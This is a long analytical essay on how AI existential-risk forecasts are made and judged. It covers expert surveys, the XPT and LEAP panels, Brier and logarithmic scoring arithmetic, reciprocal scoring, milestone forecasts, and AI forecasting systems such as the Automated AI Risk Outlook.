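Estimates depend on who answers. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to the audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In February 2026, leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a private summit on existential risks, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below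 10% and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Differences in knowledge, as well as self-selection, may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

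The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved to a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few weeks or months. Narayanan co-wrote its founding paper. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

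The ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the probability of AI causing one at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

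| Group | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts in the follow-up | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
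| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | the same | 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | the same | 2100 | 5% |

### What the spread shows

Some of the differences in the table arise because the questions differed. The safety leaders' 25% includes futures in which nobody dies, and LEAP's 5% includes disasters that most people survive. The severity threshold alone can make a large difference. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, about thirty times the figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged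 catastrophic harm at least 10% likely within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, but a million deaths or a $100 billion loss could count as catastrophic in that paper.

Even professionals have made Shendruk's mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares Dario Amodei's 25% with LEAP's 0.3% and 2% to illustrate how widely forecasts vary. It wrongly describes his figure as the chance of human extinction.

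The XPT and LEAP allow a fairer comparison, because both surveyed AI experts on the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate fell from 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 in the XPT in 2022 to 2% and 5% in LEAP in 2026. The experts were different people, and the XPT had only 30 of them, so the drop doesn't prove that experts have become less worried. But it suggests that the choice of panel can affect estimates more than four years of very rapid progress in AI.

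Everybody in the XPT and its follow-up forecast the same event, so different questions can't explain the gaps between their forecasts. In the follow-up, the gap between the medians was 250-fold at the start and about 170-fold at the end. Its participants had chosen opposite sides or been selected for their opposite views, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't create it. They disagreed about how quickly a very capable AI would come to dominate the world, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and how well people would respond.

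Narayanan and Kapoor say the numbers mostly reflect how much different samples of people "fret about AI". A 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives this some support. The median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage, and about one in 15 million when they had to give odds in the form "1 in X". If the format changed their answers that much, respondents can hardly have had a definite probability in mind.

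Asking language models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the main AI Impacts question. Their typical answer was twice the researchers' median, but the models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

Still, the forecasts in the XPT and LEAP vary as they should if people are thinking about the questions. They rise with longer deadlines and faster AI progress, and fall as the outcome becomes more extreme. The follow-up also located the disagreement fairly precisely, which a debate using terms like "serious risk" might never have done. Legislators can learn from these results what people believe and which assumptions separate 0.12% from 20%, but not which assumptions are right.

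## Whether a forecaster's record can show who is right about rare events

When neither side of a disagreement can prove the other wrong, an outsider can still compare their track records. Scott Alexander used this reasoning to defend Samotsvety's 17% estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can settle a dispute about extinction. They say that skill on other questions may not carry over, that errors about very rare events barely affect scores, and that the answer would come too late. The argument about rare events is the easiest to check because it is arithmetic.

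### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The two most common scores are:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better. Logarithmic scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.7 = −0.36. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.49 and −1.20. One score is little evidence of skill, so evaluators average over many forecasts.

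Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 90%.

The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that forecast, but a long run of good forecasts can still produce a good average. The logarithmic score for the same forecast is minus infinity, which ruins the average permanently, so unsure forecasters may be tempted to give probabilities that are too high. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that the Brier score's leniency can favor forecasts of 0%. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0% has a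 better expected Brier score than one who says anything above 0.2%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from a similar example that the score can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts. This flaw helps people who dismiss rare dangers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about people who exaggerate them.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine forecaster A, who puts the risk of extinction by AI at 1%, and forecaster B, who puts it at one in a million. A has the better record. But A might have earned it by being slightly better on everyday questions, while overstating one-in-a-million dangers by orders of magnitude. They say that no scoring rule adequately penalises such overstatement.

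*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which the forecaster who is better at predicting rare events gets the worse overall score. A test has 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and averages 0.125 on the Brier score, where lower is better. Another knows nothing about the rare events but has some skill on the others, scoring 0.15 on those instead of the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its average over all 100 questions is about 0.1.

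### Forecasters F and G

To find out how large a record would have to be, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters who are almost perfect. Both know the true probabilities of the events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so it gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is better by construction, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F to have a 95% chance of the higher score.

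G's floor is ε, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events whose true probability p is below ε, and these make up a fraction ε of all events. For such an event, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². This gap averages ε²/3 across these events and ε³/3 across all events, since the gap is zero for the rest. The same steps give an average gap of about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score.

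Narayanan and Kapoor drop the fractions and take the gap in average scores to be ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score, or 0.0001 and 0.000001. They put the variance due to luck at about 0.1 per forecast, so after N forecasts luck moves the difference in average scores by roughly √(0.1/N). To make this much smaller than the gap, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which is a hundred million and a trillion forecasts.

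The exact sum is a little worse for F. If d is the average gap and V is the variance of the difference between one forecast of F's and one of G's, then

N = 1.645² × V / d²,

because an average has a 95% chance of falling on the right side of zero when its expected value is 1.645 standard deviations away. With the exact variances, N comes to about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's arithmetic therefore holds up, and if anything they were generous.

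### Giving both forecasters the same questions

But the setup is odd in that F and G forecast different sets of events. This difference accounts for nearly all the luck that F has to overcome, since G may get easier questions or more outcomes may favor G by chance.

Evaluators usually try to avoid comparing forecasters' scores on different questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) treats raw Brier scores as a poor basis for comparison, because forecasters who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. It instead measures each person against others who answered the same question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of AI models only on questions that both answered.

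If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so luck on those questions cancels. Almost all the remaining luck comes from the rare occasions when an event in the tail happens. G then scores better, because it gave the event 1% and F gave it less. Under the logarithmic score, F does worse by ln(ε/p) with probability p. Squaring that loss, multiplying by p, averaging over the tail and multiplying by the tail's share of all events gives a variance of ε²/4. Under the Brier score, F does worse by about 2(ε − p), and the same steps give ε⁴/3.

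| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, d | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε³/3 = 0.00000033 |
| Variance V, different events | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| **Forecasts needed, different events** | **2.2 billion** | **1.9 trillion** |
| Variance V, same events | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε⁴/3 = 0.0000000033 |
| **Forecasts needed, same events** | **108,000** | **81,000** |
| **Forecasts needed, same events, all in the tail** | **1,080** | **810** |

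The bottom row follows because only one event in a hundred is in the tail. An organiser who asks only about tail events needs a hundredth as many questions.

These last figures are slightly too low because the formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which fits poorly when only four or five of the thousand events are likely to happen. A calculation without that assumption gives about 1,400 events for the logarithmic score. Even so, this one change to the setup cuts the requirement from billions or trillions of events to a number that a large tournament could manage.

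A systematic overestimate of tail risks can't be detected in a record made up of whatever questions a forecaster happened to answer, where rare events are scarce and nobody else answered the same set. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that readers can quibble with their assumptions, but they conclude that such an overestimate is "simply empirically undetectable", which is wrong as a general claim.

G is also a mild case, since G's tail forecasts are typically about double the true probabilities. Forecaster A's supposed error would be much easier to find. Suppose A gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that, so A would already look suspect.

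The same 300 misses don't confirm B's figure, because they are just as compatible with one in ten thousand as with one in a million. It would take about 30,000 misses to cast similar doubt on one in ten thousand. A record can't easily show that a very small number is right, even though it can expose a gross exaggeration fairly quickly.

Seismologists often face this problem. They divide a region into thousands of small squares and use each model to estimate the chance of an earthquake in each one. Serafini and colleagues compare two forecasts for 10,000 such squares, one giving every square a 0.1% chance and the other a third of that. If the higher forecast is exactly right, their test is inconclusive about 70% of the time with the logarithmic score and 79% with the Brier score. If the lower one is right, it is inconclusive about 85% of the time with either score. The test is stricter than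 checking which forecast scored higher, but it shows that results from 10,000 squares may not settle a threefold disagreement about something this rare.

### Where the rare events would come from

The disagreement in the XPT would take far fewer cases to settle. In 200 comparable and independent worlds, we would expect six extinctions if the AI experts' 3% were right and fewer than one if the superforecasters' 0.38% were right. That is a modest sample statistically, but we have only one world to observe.

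Tournament organizers could instead ask forecasters about a thousand rare events of other kinds, such as bank failures, coups and dam collapses. This would be worth doing because it would identify people who exaggerate every remote danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect A does. But someone could judge the risks of dam collapses and bank failures accurately and still greatly overestimate the danger from AI, or underestimate it.

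Rare harms from AI would be closer to the point. Forecasters could give the probability that AI contributes to a particular kind of fatal accident in a particular country and year, and a thousand such questions would be easy to write. They would not be independent, however, because one widely used model with a dangerous fault could cause many of the accidents at once. A standard approximation for n questions whose outcomes have a correlation of r is that they are worth

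n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand questions are worth 91, and no number of questions is ever worth more than 100. For events with a 0.5% chance each, a correlation of 0.01 means that once one has happened, the chance of any other rises to about 1.5%. That seems a low estimate for accidents that share a cause.

The rarity of extinction is less of a separate obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. When there are many comparable, independent rare events, evaluators can use scores to identify forecasters who overestimate their probability. There are no such events for AI extinction, so evaluators face the same problem as forecasters, the lack of a reference class.

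### Whether skill carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor use a hypothetical alien landing to illustrate why a forecaster's record on one kind of question may not transfer to another. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, nobody should take that prediction more seriously because of the election record.

The example is persuasive partly because the forecaster has no evidence. A good election forecaster who had spent months studying signals from space would deserve to be taken more seriously. General forecasting skill also exists. Superforecasters have been well calibrated (events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time) on subjects as different as economic output, elections and pandemics. But all those questions were answered within a short time, and most had obvious precedents. The two sides disagree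 about whether the skill extends to questions with neither quick answers nor obvious precedents.

Participants in the XPT answered short-run questions and also estimated the risk of extinction, so their short-run accuracy could be compared with their extinction estimates. In 2025 the organisers checked the first 38 questions with known outcomes, on topics such as AI tests, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

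That result shows that the better short-run forecasters didn't lean towards either side, so a policymaker couldn't choose between 3% and 0.38% by following them. It doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody knows the right answers for 2100 and so nobody can check whether the better short-run forecasters are also more accurate about the long run. The result is less surprising given that Karger and colleagues found the participants most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. If the two sides expect much the same thing by 2025, events up to 2025 can't show which side is right.

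A record of only AI forecasts might transfer better. In the reply *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman values stated probabilities partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones.

A forecaster's record bears mainly on the first of Carlsmith's six steps to extinction, whether anyone can build the dangerous systems. The later steps concern whether those systems seek power and whether people can stop them. In the 2023 follow-up to the XPT, the sceptics and the concerned experts largely agreed that such capable AI would arrive this century, but their probabilities of existential catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold. A forecaster could therefore have a perfect record on AI capabilities and still be badly wrong about the later steps.

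### Waiting for the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute expects the next large group of XPT questions to reach their deadlines in 2030, which will allow a test of forecasts made eight years ahead. But the extinction question runs to 2100, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

If AI has not caused extinction when the question closes after 78 years, the forecasters' scores will barely differ. Someone who said 3% will get a logarithmic score of −0.030, and someone who said 0.38% will get −0.004, a difference of less than 0.03. By comparison, on a single rainy day, a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance beats one who gave it 60% by 0.15.

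Scoring long-run forecasts before their deadline creates a bias. A question is settled as soon as the event happens, but if the event doesn't happen, the question stays open until the deadline. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events by 2050, and eight have happened by 2036. Those eight are the only settled questions, so the forecaster seems to have given 20% to things that always happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect with 100,000 simulated events and an imaginary forecaster who knows the exact probability of each. Before the end of the simulated period, even this forecaster's probabilities look too low. Anyone who judges forecasts of AI accidents early, by the accidents so far, will therefore tend to favour the pessimists, whether or not they are right.

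*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which Philip Tetlock co-wrote, accepts that feedback on questions about existential risk is slow and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts, which organisers can observe immediately.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If forecasters expect everyone else to aim for accuracy, they can best match the other team's median by doing the same. The most accurate answer is then a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

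Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters rewarded for agreeing could settle on something other than their best estimate. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer, even if it is a lazy one. They can avoid this problem if Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant, Anna, always does the work, and everyone believes that people who do the work reach the same answer.

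In the first test, the researchers used questions whose answers could soon be checked. In June 2021 they asked nearly 1,300 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for being closest to the truth, the second for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

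This is a good result for the method, but the superforecasters who took part were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were indirectly trying to predict those outcomes. For extinction by 2100, neither group has a prize that depends on what happens.

In the earlier Covid-19 test, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of the disease with no sudden change of policy, and then with each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought the most effective option would be a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020.

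Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a setting where reciprocal scoring did as well as traditional methods, but the evidence for equal accuracy comes from the experiment with short-run questions. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government never adopted, so Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later research and got mixed results. Other studies also found that contact tracing and bans on very large gatherings were among the weaker measures, but several found little evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

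Two of the forecasts, which assumed no sudden change of policy, could be checked against actual deaths, and both were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but there had been almost 317,000 deaths by the end of that September. The forecasters may still have ranked the policies correctly, since someone can misjudge the size of an epidemic and be right about masks. But two teams that predict each other well can share an error that their reciprocal scores won't reveal.

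Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring might overcome the long wait for outcomes, but they doubt that its assumptions hold for extinction. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they think there is too little evidence about AI for that. Karger and colleagues' case for the method also assumes that people who work hard expect others to reach the same answer. The XPT's results give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because the experts' and superforecasters' estimates still differed about eightfold after months of paid debate.

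The XPT also used a weaker form of the method, because it kept participants' predictions of one another separate from their own forecasts. Someone who put the risk at 20% and correctly guessed that superforecasters would say 0.4% earned full marks for the guess, but those marks had no bearing on their own forecast.

Forecasters must also have no shortcut for predicting one another, but the XPT's published medians now provide one. In a future tournament, the easiest way to predict superforecasters' extinction estimates will be to start from 0.38% and adjust it slightly for recent news. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that published medians will become anchors, drawing estimates closer together without anyone learning more about the risk. The narrower range would then look like growing agreement among experts.

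So far there is little sign that forecasters stay close to earlier published figures. The LEAP experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was less than half the XPT experts' published median. But this is a weak test, because the LEAP experts were asked for their own views, and the worry is greatest where people earn money by guessing what everyone else will say.

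## What forecasts that can be checked have shown since 2024

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, rather than extinction. Forecasters can build a track record on milestones. The policies at stake, such as preparing for job losses, also tend to be milder than a halt to AI development, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters less whether every reasonable person would accept a forecast. Many milestone forecasts have come due since 2024, and AI systems have also become good forecasters.

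### How the wording decides the answer

When the essay appeared, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had together put the probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The fine print defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% on that definition but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers. They write that if they agreed with the forecast in the ordinary sense of the words, they would want governments to treat a safe transition to such AI as a global priority.

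A narrow question is easy to settle but may miss what people wanted to know, while a broad one can lead to disputes about whether the event has happened. The XPT's organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The wording ensures that the question can be settled, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom as well as on progress in AI.

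LEAP had a similar problem in June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a legislator who wanted to know whether governments would step in would probably have counted it.

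Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer tests that resemble real work, and studies of how people do their jobs with AI. They think direct forecasts of economic or political effects could be even more useful, but accept that these are harder to define and measure.

### The XPT's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for four AI tests among the XPT's first 38 settled questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

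| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four results came from the same development, the unexpectedly fast improvement of AI models, so they are not independent. If they were, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence. Counting the results as a single surprise gives less than 3 to 1.

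Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on green technology.

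Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the domain experts were more accurate on AI. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who puts any stock in the XPT's extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters', since past research had found domain experts to be worse at forecasting. The tournament results remove much of the reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the domain experts' 3%, but they don't show that 3% is right, and the more accurate forecasters in the tournament didn't lean towards either side.

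The participants clearly had some skill, because they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters could score well on such questions by expecting the world to carry on much as before, which is the expectation in dispute when people disagree about extinction.

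### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be slower than it was. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

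| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | by the end of 2026, AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
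| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but events overall have moved at 70–90% of the pace it forecast. It is still one of the more accurate forecasts Todd examined. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

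Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. At a steady rate of doubling, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but he had expected a score of 10% to reach only about 12% in that time.

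Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. But their larger errors were underestimates, by about 13 points on a test of simple computer use and 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasters have since adjusted. Over nine months, LEAP's panelists raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

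These results give mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of exam-style tests. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says there has been none, even though AI can solve nearly all of FrontierMath. But in mathematics, the test scores were a better guide than Todd had assumed. He thought AI might do well on problems with known answers but still lack new ideas, and he gave only a 7% chance that it would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

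### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster for the chance that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the question was read. The three forecasts are close, but nobody will know before 2040 whether they are right.

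The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses questions that can be answered sooner. Half come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the two kinds of question combined. Cassi AI's system also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

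On the scale described in Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50. In October superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, so even the best forecasters were closer to 50 than to 100. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 68.9% to what then happened would also score 68.9, with a Brier score of about 0.097.

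A weakness of the comparison, Harford points out, is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but its organisers admit that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and they planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions before anyone knows the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments up to May, points out that several earlier claims of AI matching superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. Information about the outcome can then leak into an AI's training data or search results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores from all six comparisons so far, where zero would mean that the team of AI systems had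 done as well as the professionals.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. The AI team consisted of the ten best systems, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding weaker systems made the combined forecast worse.

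AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an AI system came third in the spring cup, and in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. They finished the summer cup in first and second place, AFP reported. De Neufville, who works with the company whose system came third, compares such cups to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI systems forecast as well as people. According to the Metaculus review, human professionals now use AI themselves. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues for combining human and AI forecasting in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

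The best AI systems now answer short-run forecasting questions as well as the best people, or very nearly so. They have improved quickly since mid-2025, which encouraged the Forecasting Research Institute to ask them about catastrophe.

### How AIRO works

The Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Because they came from only two companies, they may well share errors.

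The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO publishes each model's answers and their unweighted median.

The most severe outcome is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models estimate its probability over periods from six months to the end of the century, both for any cause and for AI as the immediate cause. They also estimate the chance that AI will make it possible to disempower humanity. Below that level, AIRO covers total harm from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents involving misaligned AI. Harm can reach each threshold through deaths, illness or financial loss. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220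 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million, so harm can reach it with fewer than 100,000 deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for 10 September. The LEAP experts' answers to similar questions in May and June stand beside them.

| Deadline | AIRO, AI-caused | LEAP experts, AI-caused | AIRO, any cause | LEAP experts, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
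| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models estimated a higher risk from AI than the experts did, and their figures imply that the risk is greatest in the 2030s and 2040s. It averages about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, compared with 0.01% for the first 12 months and roughly 0.13 points a year after 2050. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. Since the median of the four models was 6%, the other two estimates must be between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the rest.

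AIRO also examines how the danger depends on AI progress. In September, the models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. If progress is assumed to reach the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, a fairly fast outcome, the estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios are much further apart, and its experts' median for 2030 was 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one.

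### Which of AIRO's questions anyone can score

AIRO's most severe outcome would leave most of humanity alive, so someone could in principle score the forecast. But the questions differ greatly in how soon they will have an answer and how much people could learn from it.

| Question | When an answer will exist | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch index | after six months | it measures AI progress and says nothing about danger |
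| Smaller incidents, such as costly cyberattacks | within months or years | people may dispute the cost and whether AI caused it |
| Death of a tenth of humanity, by 2030 or sooner | at the deadline | if it doesn't happen, everyone scores almost the same |
| The same, by 2050 or 2100 | after decades | today's models will be long out of use |
| AI-enabled disempowerment | unclear | people would have to agree that it had happened |
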